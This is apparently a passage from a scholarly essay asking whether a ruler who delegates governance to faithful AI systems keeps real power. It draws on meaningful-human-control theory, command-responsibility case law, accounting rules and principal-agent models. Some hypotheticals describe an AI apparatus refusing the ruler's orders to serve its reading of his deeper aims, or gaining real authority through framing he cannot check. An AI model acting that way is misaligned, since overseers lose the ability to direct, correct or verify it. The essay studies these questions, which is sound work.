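Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the theory of moral responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The book distinguishes two kinds of control, using the example of a driving-school car in which the instructor has a second set of controls. The learner steers to the right and the instructor lets her, but if she had tried to go left, he would have taken over and made the car go right anyway. The learner has guidance control, because the car turns right as a result of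 how she steers it. She lacks regulative control, which would also require the ability to make the car go somewhere else.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility. If the learner driver deliberately drives over a flower bed on the right, she is to blame, even if her instructor would have driven over it had she refused. But she fails Goldman's test for power over the car's direction, because the car would have gone right even if she had wanted it to go left. People can therefore be responsible for outcomes over which they have no power.

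The ruler is more like the driving instructor, since the AI systems do the steering and he can take over. But he cannot understand what they are doing, so he cannot tell when he should intervene.

Guidance control has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, at least moderately well. An agoraphobic man who cannot leave the house to help someone lying in the street, even though he agrees that he ought to, is not responding to a reason he accepts. Second, the process must be the person's own, and not the result of brainwashing or manipulation. People make a process their own by recognising that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin afterwards, because he chose to rely on it.

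Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines, drawing on philosophers who argue that notebooks, instruments and other objects can form part of a person's thinking. On this view, an autonomous weapon can be part of the process through which a commander acts. Extending the idea to an entire state apparatus seems bolder, since the apparatus does more of the thinking than a weapon does. But it is less strange than treating ministers as part of the ruler's decision process, because ministers, unlike a faithful apparatus, have aims of their own.

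### Following the ruler's reasons

The first condition becomes what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking. A system under meaningful human control must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They take the word from the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. In their example, a viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows the previous year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer win, and switches off, thinking he has seen the end of the current match. Play resumes, and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

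A system must track the relevant facts, such as whether children are near a target. It must also track people's reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different.

The province seems to meet both requirements on deaths. The apparatus changed the bus timetables because two crowds used to meet at a station. If they had met at a market, it would presumably have changed something there. The second requirement is much like Goldman's test, which the ruler passes on deaths, but it applies to a system rather than a person.

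Tracking does not require anyone to operate the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda that a weapon can remain under human control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself, although they doubt that existing military procedures are enough to ensure this. The people whose reasons a system tracks can be designers, programmers or legislators rather than users. Calvert also counts regulators, and even society as a whole, among those who can exert control from a distance. So the fact that a ruler never operates the system himself does not show that he lacks control of it.

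Nathan Wood gives examples of how someone can control a weapon in advance. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Some anti-tank weapons can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can control what such a weapon will hit without watching it, by keeping it away from farmland or using it at night when the farmers are at home.

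The words "without bloodshed" are a limit of this kind, and probably the most valuable part of the ruler's order. But the commander can set good limits because he knows what the weapon mistakes for a tank. The ruler does not know which things his apparatus confuses, so he can rule out only the disasters he can already imagine. Wood also holds that responsible use requires narrow limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and an apparatus that runs a whole state has no such limits.

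It can also be hard to tell whether a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolves stood in snow, so the program would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. An apparatus that learned the ruler's wishes from his past decisions could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose he pardoned rioters three times, always in port towns, because he needed the dockers. If the apparatus treated this as general leniency, its plans would suit him on the coast but be too mild for him inland. He might not find out, because he would never see the harsher plan he would have preferred.

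Even a system that tracks someone's reasons perfectly must sometimes choose between them, because people have reasons at several levels. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, and ultimately to be rested and do well at work the next day. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the first kind of reason proximal and the last kind distal. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a rule they suggest for autonomous cars, which is to follow a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel for pleasure but fails to slow down for an obstacle, so the car takes back control because she also wants to stay alive.

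Suppose that in the sixth week the ruler loses his temper and orders the arrest of every preacher in the province. The apparatus predicts riots and deaths. Under the rule for cars, it would refuse to make the arrests, to uphold his earlier order. He may be grateful for this later. But if it happened often, the apparatus would be following its interpretation of his deeper aims instead of his orders, and he could not check whether that interpretation was right.

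### The person who has to understand

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one human who helps design, program, operate or deploy the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold him responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the condition to ensure that people in the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards.

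It is unclear how much a person has to understand. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves or whether one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and notes that the framework deliberately leaves this open to suit different uses. A general needs to know what a shell does to a house, but not the chemistry of explosives. The requirement does not cover the reasons for every measure, which makes it easier to meet.

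The ruler could meet a very lenient version of the condition. He knows that the apparatus usually ends unrest and that it can do so without deaths. But the condition also covers the possible effects of using it, many of which he cannot understand. He may not know that it can calm a town by making neighbours distrust each other, or what such a town will be like in ten years. The ruler fails the first half of the condition on any reading strict enough to exclude the man with the button.

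He has less trouble with the second half, because he knows that people will hold him responsible. He may even have built his reign on taking the credit. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who increasingly depend on computers for their decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences. A ruler who has approved thousands of measures he did not understand may begin to see them as events he did not cause.

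The condition requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but assume that the army will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they meet both requirements, but no one person does. An autocrat's government might have the same problem if its engineers know a good deal about how the AI systems work but the ruler alone answers for what the systems do.

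Kozlovski uses a case from Baum and colleagues to show how this affects responsibility. Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited computer system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it is not, and he cannot see how it reached its recommendation. Kozlovski distinguishes three senses in which Herbert might be responsible for the discrimination. He is not accountable for it, in the sense of deserving blame, because he could not have known about it. He is not answerable for it, because he cannot explain the recommendation. It is also not attributable to him, because it does not express his values.

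The ruler cannot explain why the preacher went home on a Tuesday either. If the apparatus treated one ethnic group more harshly than another, he might not know, and the difference might not reflect anything he values. But he has a weaker excuse than Herbert, who was using one accredited tool at work. Van den Hoven argues that pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether cockpit systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who fails to check may be responsible for a later collision, even if he could no longer prevent it. Similarly, the ruler may be to blame for handing his state to an apparatus he knew he would not understand.

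### Being to blame and being in power

Meaningful human control was intended to answer three objections to autonomous weapons. Such weapons might be unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians, as the law requires. It might be wrong in itself for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies. And after a war crime, there might be nobody a court could justly hold responsible. None of these objections is about the commander's power, so the concept may mislead when the question is about power.

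Tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision can make a ruler look more powerful than he is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver, who is responsible for an accident because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. This does not mean he was in control of the car when it crashed. A ruler's responsibility for what his AI systems do may likewise go back to the day he installed them, and the law has a separate doctrine, command responsibility, for superiors who let their subordinates commit crimes. But showing that the ruler is to blame for an outcome does not show that it happened because he wanted it.

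The same gap appears in an objection that Nathan Wood raises against tracking. A man who fires a gun blindly into the air has no control over where each bullet lands. Wood says the man still has meaningful human control over his gun and is merely using it in a negligent and criminal way. This makes sense as a claim about guilt, since otherwise people could escape blame by closing their eyes. But the dispute about the ruler is about control over outcomes, and a man who fires into the air over a town cannot decide whose roof he hits.

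The concept can also make a ruler look less powerful than he is. A king might believe that spirits carry out his orders and understand nothing about the apparatus that actually does. He would fail the tracing condition completely, yet whether rebels lived would still depend on what he wanted. He would clearly not be a figurehead, although his ignorance would make him dangerous and he could plan only with the powers he knew about.

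Finally, a system can be under meaningful human control without being under the ruler's control. The tracing condition requires only that some human understands the system and recognises his own responsibility. If the ruler hired one engineer who did both, the apparatus would meet the condition even though the ruler understood no more than before. This is a strength for those who want to prevent war crimes, because any competent and conscientious person in the chain may be able to prevent one, but it is less reassuring for a ruler who wants to know whether he still governs.

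### Whose reasons, and which

Tracking seems to have more to do with power than tracing does, but its definition refers to *relevant* moral reasons, and someone has to decide which those are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that an autonomous car should follow the traffic laws and perhaps some unwritten customs of the road, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them. Similarly, the relevant reasons for a police force might be those of the law or of the people it polices. A force that tracked these reasons would be under meaningful human control, but it might ignore the ruler altogether.

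Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad ends. They describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because it gives her an advantage. In their view the weapon still meets the tracking condition, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are the wrong ones. An obedient apparatus that carried out a massacre would presumably meet it too. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about the driver, since the commander's reasons seem to count as relevant merely because they are hers, while the driver's do not.

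Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, attributes part of the problem to an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is the one for which a person acts, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

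Veluwenkamp argues that systems must track normative reasons, meaning good reasons for acting. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is meant to explain why a drug addict or a hypnotised person is not fully responsible. Both act on beliefs and desires, so both respond to motivating reasons, but they cannot respond to the good reasons they have for acting differently. If the appeal of meaningful human control comes from this theory, it must also require systems to track good reasons.

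This is a convincing reading of the theory, but it makes tracking a poor measure of the ruler's power. Suppose he wants a preacher locked up because he believes the man started a riot, when the man actually stopped one. An apparatus that tracks the facts would leave the preacher alone. If the ruler cares only about catching rioters, he loses nothing, because the apparatus has corrected his mistake and served his aim. But suppose he knows the preacher is innocent and still wants him locked up. An apparatus that tracks normative reasons would not do it. The better it tracked them, the more often a wicked ruler would fail to get his way, and even a good ruler would get his way only because he happened to want what was right.

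Kozlovski raises a similar doubt with a less sinister example. A gambling addict tells his autonomous car to drive him to a casino, where he will lose the money for his child's education. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. If it did, it might be acting in his interest, but few people would say he was in control of it.

Veluwenkamp's second criticism concerns the link between tracking and responsibility. Some who use the framework think tracking helps identify who is responsible, because the person whose reasons a system tracks is the person in control. This works only if reasons belong to particular people. But according to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same reason to do whatever produces the most happiness, so a reason for the operator is equally a reason for the designer. A system could then track all the relevant reasons perfectly without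 this showing who was in control of it.

Veluwenkamp sees three ways out. The first is to deny that reasons are shared in this way, which means rejecting many moral theories. The second is to let systems track motivating reasons, but then the framework loses the support of the theory of responsibility it came from. The third, which he prefers, is to give up the idea that tracking identifies who is responsible and leave this entirely to tracing. The ruler would then not count as the person in control, however closely the apparatus followed his wishes, because he fails the tracing condition.

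The second solution suits the question of power better. It separates tracking from theories of moral responsibility, but the question of the ruler's power does not depend on those theories. Motivating reasons are states of a particular person's mind, so it makes sense to ask whether the apparatus follows the ruler's reasons rather than those of his general or his engineers. Tracking then becomes a useful test of whether the ruler's power is real, although it no longer has much to do with whether anyone is responsible or any killing is lawful.

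### When reasons leave several plans open

Even then, the ruler's reasons may not settle what the apparatus should do. Kozlovski argues that this is common, and that work on meaningful human control has neglected it. He relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that people's reasons usually allow several options, none of which is the best. In Raz's example, someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better for this person, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't.

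Kozlovski's own example, in which soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages and bad conditions, is close to that of the province. Commanders have negotiated with mutineers, punished them harshly or had some of them executed. A commander has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to build a system that gives each consideration a number and calculates the best response. More information or computing power would not help, because there may be no single best response.

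This is a problem even if the apparatus knows the ruler perfectly. Suppose nothing he cares about settles the choice between cheap bread and jobs on another coast, and the apparatus chooses jobs. It has not disobeyed or misunderstood him, but an equally faithful apparatus might have chosen cheap bread.

Such freedom is often harmless. A king who orders a palace is not a figurehead just because the architect chooses the shape of the windows. The king could have chosen it himself, and the architect would have obeyed. The ruler could likewise have insisted on bread, so he has power over the choice in Goldman's sense, provided that he could form a preference about it. But if he has none, his wishes cannot explain why the province got jobs.

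The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, thinks such choices matter to people for this reason. When their reasons run out, they can commit themselves to one of the options, and the commitment gives them a new reason to prefer it. Someone who decides to become a clarinettist partly makes herself the kind of person for whom that is the right life. If Chang is right, a ruler who hands over all such choices loses this way of shaping who he is. A commander who pardons mutineers becomes a more merciful commander, and his later decisions may follow from that. If the apparatus pardons them on the ruler's behalf, the pardon does not commit him to mercy, and he may never learn that there was a choice.

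He could ask for an explanation, but it might not help much. Kozlovski imagines a meal-planning system that recommends a banana rather than a pear and gives creaminess as its reason. When the user asks whether creaminess is better than sweetness, the system says no, and that it chose the banana simply because bananas are creamy. If the ruler asked why the young men got jobs on the coast, he might learn that the jobs gave them an income. That would be a true and good reason, but it would not tell him why they got jobs rather than bread.

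Some theorists therefore want AI systems to make no recommendation when the reasons leave a choice open. Kozlovski objects that such a system might be of little use if these cases are common. There could be hundreds in the province in eleven weeks. The apparatus could return only the most important ones to the ruler, who would then at least choose between bread and jobs himself. But this would help only with plans whose results he can picture.

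## How law treats control that is held but not used

Courts and accountants regularly have to decide whether someone controlled events that they could have directed but did not. A general's guilt, a government's liability or the debts a company must declare can depend on the answer. The rules for deciding this were not meant for AI systems, but often deal with a similar situation, in which subordinates did the work without a specific order from their superior.

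### Yamashita's troops

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's 14th Army Group in the Philippines from October 1944 until the surrender, and was military governor there. American prosecutors listed 123 acts or series of acts by his forces. The first was a plan to exterminate much of the population of Batangas Province, in which the troops mistreated and killed more than 25,000 unarmed civilians. The prosecutors charged Yamashita with failing to control his men, without alleging that he had ordered any of these acts, and an American military commission convicted him.

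The US Supreme Court upheld the charge against Yamashita in 1946. In the extracts in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, Chief Justice Stone holds that a commander must take measures "within his power" to protect prisoners and civilians. He reasoned that the law of war could hardly protect anyone if the commander of an invading army could neglect these measures with impunity.

Justice Murphy wrote in dissent that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his hold over his troops, and were now condemning him for losing that hold. Stone answered that nobody contended the commission had blamed Yamashita for failing to do what was beyond his control. Although the two judges disagreed about much else, neither thought a general should be held responsible for what he could not control.

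The charge makes sense only if unused control counts as control. If a general had control only while giving orders, he could not be held responsible for letting his troops do as they liked.

### The ability to prevent or punish

Zdravko Mucić ran the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia in 1992 without any formal appointment. He appealed against his conviction for his guards' crimes, partly by arguing that he had lacked authority over them. The appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY (2001), held that a superior is someone with effective control, meaning "a material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct", and that a formal title does not settle the question. Mucić's own defence had supplied some of the evidence against him by arguing that discipline was far better when he was in the camp and that offenders tried to hide their crimes from him.

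Neither a title nor influence is enough without this ability. Judges may presume that an officer with formal authority has effective control, but evidence can rebut the presumption. Prosecutors argued that Zejnil Delalić, another defendant, was responsible because he had substantial influence over the camp. The judges found too little support for this standard in the practice of states and courts, according to *Effective control v. substantial influence*, part of a case-law database kept by the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor.

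By this standard, Childeric III would not have been a superior despite his title, because he could neither restrain Pepin's men nor punish them. The ruler in the province case would be a superior, because the apparatus would stop any measure he told it to stop. The doctrine itself may not cover him, since it requires a subordinate who commits a crime and an AI system presumably cannot commit one, but its test of control can still be applied to his case.

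### What a superior has to know

A superior who has effective control is guilty only if he also knew of the crimes, or "had reason to know" of them, and then failed to act. The prosecutors in the Čelebići case wanted "reason to know" to cover a commander who lacks information because he has seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. The ICTY judges refused, saying that failing to set up a monitoring system may be a disciplinary offence but is not necessarily a crime.

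The judges required that information be available which would have put the superior on notice. It can be quite general, for example that some of his soldiers are violent or had been drinking before a mission, and he need not have read it. The judges interpreted Yamashita's conviction in the same way, reasoning that the atrocities were so widespread and went on so long that he had enough notice to investigate.

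Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets two standards for when a superior is responsible for subordinates' crimes. A military commander is responsible if he knew or "should have known" of the crimes (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*). Any other superior is responsible only if he knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them (University of Nottingham, *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*). A document in the ICC's court records notes that even the earliest drafts included "should have known", although an earlier diplomatic conference on the laws of war had specifically abandoned the phrase.

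Suppose the apparatus in the province keeps detainees awake for days to get the names of organisers, and that this is a crime such a court could try. Nobody dies, so the apparatus detects no conflict with the ruler's order. The only information in his summary is that the interviews have been productive. If a plain account of them is in his office, unread, he had reason to know under the Čelebići standard. But if the only record is millions of entries that nobody except the apparatus can interpret, opening it would not put him on notice of anything. A ruler therefore has a better defence if he cannot understand his files than if he does not bother to read them.

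Article 28 would probably also protect him where he acts as a civilian superior, for instance over the police. Information he cannot follow does not clearly indicate anything to him, so he can hardly have consciously disregarded it. He would be at greater risk of conviction as commander of the army, because a prosecutor could argue that he should have known, since a careful commander would not have run an army on systems he could not follow. That argument would move the blame back to an earlier decision, as tracing does.

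The Čelebići judges left one way to convict a superior who keeps himself ignorant. A court may presume that he knew if he had the means to find out and deliberately did not. The presumption would apply to a ruler who told the apparatus not to tell him the details, but not to one who asked for them and could not understand the answer.

The courts thus seem to treat a blind veto as control without guilt, which conflicts with the comparison to the man in front of the safe. But judges have had little reason to decide whether ignorance removes control or only guilt, because the defendant goes free either way. The IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control* gives some support to the view that ignorance removes control. It records that a superior lacks the material ability to prevent or punish crimes if he could not do what that requires, which arguably includes finding out about them.

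### Rebels with a foreign sponsor

Governments also act through people who are not their officials. In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua claimed that the United States had devised the contras' strategy and directed their tactics. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the contras' abuses of civilians and prisoners counted as acts of the United States.

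The International Court of Justice held that even general control over the contras, who depended heavily on American help, would not make the United States responsible for their abuses. It would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The court therefore did not hold the United States responsible for what the contras did to their victims. It did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct in helping them, and for some attacks by Latin American agents whom its officials had paid and instructed, such as the mining of Nicaraguan ports.

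The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY 1999) rejected this test for organised armed groups in the case of Duško Tadić. Some of the charges against him applied only if the war was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was still acting for Yugoslavia after the Yugoslav army officially withdrew in May 1992. The tribunal held that overall control of such a group is enough. The state must do more than pay and equip the group. It must also have some part in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions, but it need not choose targets or order particular operations.

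The judges reasoned that a member of an organised group normally follows its rules and obeys its leader, so control of the whole group extends to what its members do. They still required specific instructions, or public approval afterwards, for acts by individuals and loose crowds. But in 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court kept its own test for deciding whether a state is responsible.

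If the apparatus counts as an organ of the autocrat's state, neither test is needed to hold the state responsible, because states answer for their organs anyway. The two tests give different results when applied to the ruler's own control. He probably has overall control because he pays for the apparatus, equips it and sets its aims, although he contributed only one sentence to planning the campaign. He has effective control over whether people die, because he gave a specific instruction about that. But he gave none about the preacher, the buses or the port, so he lacks effective control over those operations.

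Failing the stricter test matters less for the autocrat than it did for the United States. The contras were fighting their own war, so their need for American money did not show that they did what Washington wanted in any particular village. Specific instructions from Washington would have been good evidence that they were carrying out its will. Faithful AI systems carry out the autocrat's will, as far as they understand it, whether or not he gives such instructions.

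The stricter test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose the apparatus drafts a separate order for each of its several thousand measures, and the ruler signs them all without understanding them. On paper he has now given specific instructions for every operation, but his wishes have no more effect on the province than before.

### Owners who never intervene

Accountants have the most explicit rule about unused control. A company that controls another must present the accounts of both as those of a single business. International Financial Reporting Standard 10 (IFRS 10), which the *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012) brought into EU law, defines when an investor has control. It must have all of the following:

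- power over the company, meaning existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns;
- exposure, or rights, to returns that vary with the company's performance;
- the ability to use its power to affect the amount of those returns.

An investor has this power even if it has never used it. In one of the standard's examples, an investor holds 40 per cent of the votes and twelve others hold 5 per cent each. An agreement lets the large investor appoint and dismiss the managers and set their pay. These rights give the investor power over the company, and accountants must ignore whether it has ever dismissed anyone and how likely it is to do so.

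Another example is a company whose only assets are debts that others owe it. Collecting the payments is routine, so the only decisions that matter are about what to do when a debtor defaults. Whoever can make those decisions has power over the company, even if no debtor has ever defaulted. This is close to Pettit's virtual control, except that accountants do not ask whether the investor is ready to step in. The example also depends on missed payments being easy to notice, whereas much of what could go wrong in the province is not.

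Some rights to intervene are protective and give no power. A bank that can seize a borrower's assets if the loan goes unpaid does not run the borrower's business. The ruler's rights are much wider, since he can change any measure at any time for any reason. But if he can recognise only disasters, he may intervene about as often as the bank does, and for similar reasons.

Rights also count only if the holder has the practical ability to exercise them. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* lists several barriers that may prevent this, two of which are relevant to the ruler. One is being unable to obtain the necessary information. The ruler can obtain it, because the apparatus would give him any file he asked for, but he cannot use it. The standard does not mention this problem, perhaps because an investor who cannot read a balance sheet can hire someone who can. The other barrier is a lack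 of alternative managers able to do specialised work. The ruler's right to dismiss the apparatus may be of little use if nothing else could run the state.

Power also depends on whether its holder can use it in time. In the standard's example, a majority shareholder who must wait thirty days for a special meeting still has power, because the company's policies can change only at such meetings and nothing important is decided in the meantime. A ruler who needed a month to study a measure would be in a different position, because the apparatus acts every day and the campaign lasts only eleven weeks.

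The accounting rules on delegation give more support to the view that the autocrat still rules. Accountants treat decision-making rights that an investor has delegated to an agent as the investor's own. A fund manager may choose what to buy and sell and still be an agent, because he acts mainly for his clients. If a single party can in practice dismiss a decision maker without cause, that alone makes the decision maker an agent. So if the autocrat could in practice replace the apparatus, an accountant would count its thousands of decisions as exercises of his power.

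But control in this sense does not require good judgment. An investor must be able to affect its returns, and ruining the company would affect them. The ruler's returns are his income and safety, which depend on what happens in the province. He could change both by choosing at random between cheap bread and jobs on the coast, without knowing how to get what he wanted.

### Control for the sake of accountability

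Under all these rules, a person can have control without using it, and practical ability counts, not just formal title. This supports the view that the ruler does not lose power merely by not using it. But lawyers also have reasons for finding someone in control that have little to do with whose wishes determined the outcome.

The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* says that, to make the system for repressing war crimes effective, superiors should answer for failing to act. The Tadić judges worried that states might use the lack of specific instructions as an excuse. These are good reasons to impose a duty, even on a superior who wanted something quite different to happen.

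The ICTY judges cite a case showing that a state can be responsible for acts it does not control. Mexican soldiers ordered to protect some Americans from a mob joined it instead, and the Americans were killed. In 1926 an international commission held Mexico liable. It reasoned that soldiers who loot or injure people always disobey some order, so if disobedience were an excuse, no government would ever have to pay for such crimes.

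A state can also become responsible for an act by approving it afterwards. The students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not acting for Iran at first, but the International Court of Justice treated them as agents of the state from the time Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation. A ruler who praises his AI systems each morning for what they did the day before may likewise become responsible for those actions, but his praise comes too late to have influenced them.

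Law and accounting also have rules for doubtful cases. Prosecutors must prove effective control beyond reasonable doubt, as the IRMCT's *Superior responsibility* explains, and IFRS 10 treats an investor whose power remains unclear as not controlling the company. These rules let courts and accountants reach a decision when control is uncertain, but a ruler acquitted for lack of proof might still have been in control.

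## Who decides when the servant knows more than the ruler

Judges ask whether a superior could have stopped his subordinates, while sociologists and economists have more often asked who decides when a subordinate knows much more than his superior. They mostly had officials, managers and workers in mind, but their work helps distinguish what a ruler loses through his own ignorance from what he loses through his servants' disloyalty.

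### The dilettante and the expert

In his early twentieth-century essay *Bureaucracy*, Weber compares a political master who deals with trained officials to "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true of every kind of master, including voters who can remove officials, parliaments that can bring down a government, and kings.

Weber thought an absolute monarch was in a worse position than a constitutional king, even though nobody can overrule him. A constitutional king hears other people criticise his officials in public, which helps him to control them, while an absolute monarch gets all his information from the officials themselves. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. *Bureaucracy* also describes Russian ministries that fought by intrigue and bombarded one another with long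 memoranda, which the czar, as an amateur, could not judge.

Weber argues that officials know more than their master and also want different things. This difference in aims explains most of what happened to Frederick. He knew what he wanted, and he could have asked any peasant whether serfdom had ended, but his decrees failed because the officials did not care to carry them out. Weber also says that bureaucracies try to increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, partly out of an interest in power. The Persian shah's treasury officials, for example, used a secret script. A faithful apparatus has no such interest, so it would have freed the serfs and explained the budget as well as it could.

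The czar's problem with the memoranda is different, because he would have been just as helpless if they had all been honest. This part of Weber's argument applies fully to an autocrat with a faithful apparatus, who also gets all his information from the servants he is supposed to direct.

Weber did not think that being indispensable was enough to give a servant power. He pointed out that slave economies could not do without their slaves, yet the slaves did not rule. He also described how monarchs defended themselves against experts. Some presided over councils where experts kept one another in check. Frederick William I of Prussia almost never attended his ministers' meetings, but had considerable influence through the comments he wrote in the margins of their papers. A monarch could also easily replace a troublesome official, because plenty of others wanted the job.

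These defences would not help the autocrat much. He could set up a second apparatus to criticise the first, but if the two disagreed, he would have to choose between arguments he could not follow. Replacing the apparatus would be hard too. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI has replaced human expertise, a government struggles to take the work back, because it has lost the necessary skills and has already spent so much on the change. The paper applies to AI what political scientists call the competence-control dilemma. Principals look for capable agents, but they find it difficult to monitor or overrule agents who are far more expert than they are.

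### A model of delegated decisions

In Weber's examples the officials are both better informed than the ruler and not fully loyal to him, so it is hard to tell how much harm came from his ignorance and how much from their disloyalty. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) presents an economic model in which knowledge and loyalty can vary separately. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision. But if she knows much less than he does, and their aims do not conflict too much, she will usually do better to let it stand.

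In the model, a principal and an agent choose one project from several that look identical at first. For the ruler, these could be plans for ending the unrest. The best plan for him is worth B. At least one plan would be a disaster, so a ruler who knows nothing about them is better off choosing none than picking at random. He studies the plans and has probability E of learning what each is worth. The agent also studies them and has probability e of learning this.

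The agent then proposes his own favorite plan. In the simplest version of the model, this plan is worth B to the ruler with probability α and nothing otherwise. Aghion and Tirole call α congruence. An agent with α = 1 always proposes what the ruler would have picked with full information, while an agent with α = 0.5 does so half the time.

There are three possible results:

- With probability E, the ruler knows which plan is best for him and orders it. He gets B.
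- With probability (1 − E)e, the ruler does not know but the agent does. The ruler approves the agent's proposal, which is worth αB to him on average.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither of them knows. Nothing happens, and the ruler gets nothing.

The ruler approves in the second case because the proposal may be good for him and will not be a disaster, whereas a plan of his own choosing might be. Before he pays for the effort of studying the plans, his expected payoff is therefore:

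EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose B = 100, E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, so the ruler understands little and the agent understands nearly everything. The ruler then decides on his own knowledge 10 per cent of the time and approves the agent's proposal 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). In the remaining 9 per cent, neither has a plan. The ruler gets 10 + 81 = 91 if the agent is completely faithful, and 10 + 40.5 = 50.5 if the agent is half-faithful (α = 0.5).

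In both cases the ruler has all the formal authority, and the agent has real authority over 81 per cent of the decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI advisers. A system that chooses which options to present and how to describe the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign everything. But in the model, the ruler loses very little through his ignorance when the agent is faithful. He gets 91 out of 100, and he loses the other 9 only because the agent, like him, sometimes fails to find a plan.

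### What understanding is worth

The model can also show how much the ruler would gain by understanding more. When he learns which plan is best, he gets B. If he had not learned it, he would have got αeB on average from the agent. The value to him of one more unit of his own knowledge is the difference:

B(1 − αe)

A full unit of the ruler's knowledge, from never knowing the best plan to always knowing it, is worth 100 × (1 − 0.9) = 10 with the faithful agent and 100 × (1 − 0.45) = 55 with the half-faithful agent. If the faithful agent always found the best plan, the ruler's own knowledge would be worth nothing.

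Studying the plans also takes time and effort. Suppose this burden on the ruler equals 50E², so that each further bit of understanding takes more effort than the one before. He will keep studying until the next bit takes as much effort as it is worth. If e stays at 0.9, the results are as follows.

| | Faithful agent (α = 1) | Half-faithful agent (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a full unit of the ruler's knowledge | 10 | 55 |
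| How often he learns which plan is best (E) | 10% | 55% |
| How often he approves the agent's proposal | 81% | 40.5% |
| His payoff after the cost of studying | 90.5 | 60.1 |

The ruler with the faithful agent is much better off but understands much less, because he has no reason to study plans that are nearly always the ones he would have chosen. Aghion and Tirole find the same effect when a boss uses pay to align a subordinate's aims with her own. The more closely their aims align, the more real authority the subordinate has, partly because the boss has less reason to check his work.

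This result depends on what the ruler values, because the formula counts understanding only as a way of getting better plans. A ruler who enjoyed governing, or thought it his duty to know why his police had released a preacher, would study more than the amount in the table, though he would bear the burden of the extra study himself.

Haste has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who can start to investigate only after the agent has made a proposal, while the benefits of acting shrink with every day's delay. Leaving aside discounting of the future, she should approve the proposal at once if

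α / (1 − α) ≥ hT

where h is her chance per week of working out which project is best, and T is the number of weeks in which the project can do any good. If the ruler had a 5 per cent chance per week of understanding the plans, and eleven weeks in all, hT would be 0.55. He should then approve at once unless α is below about 0.35. Even the half-faithful agent would get its way without any check.

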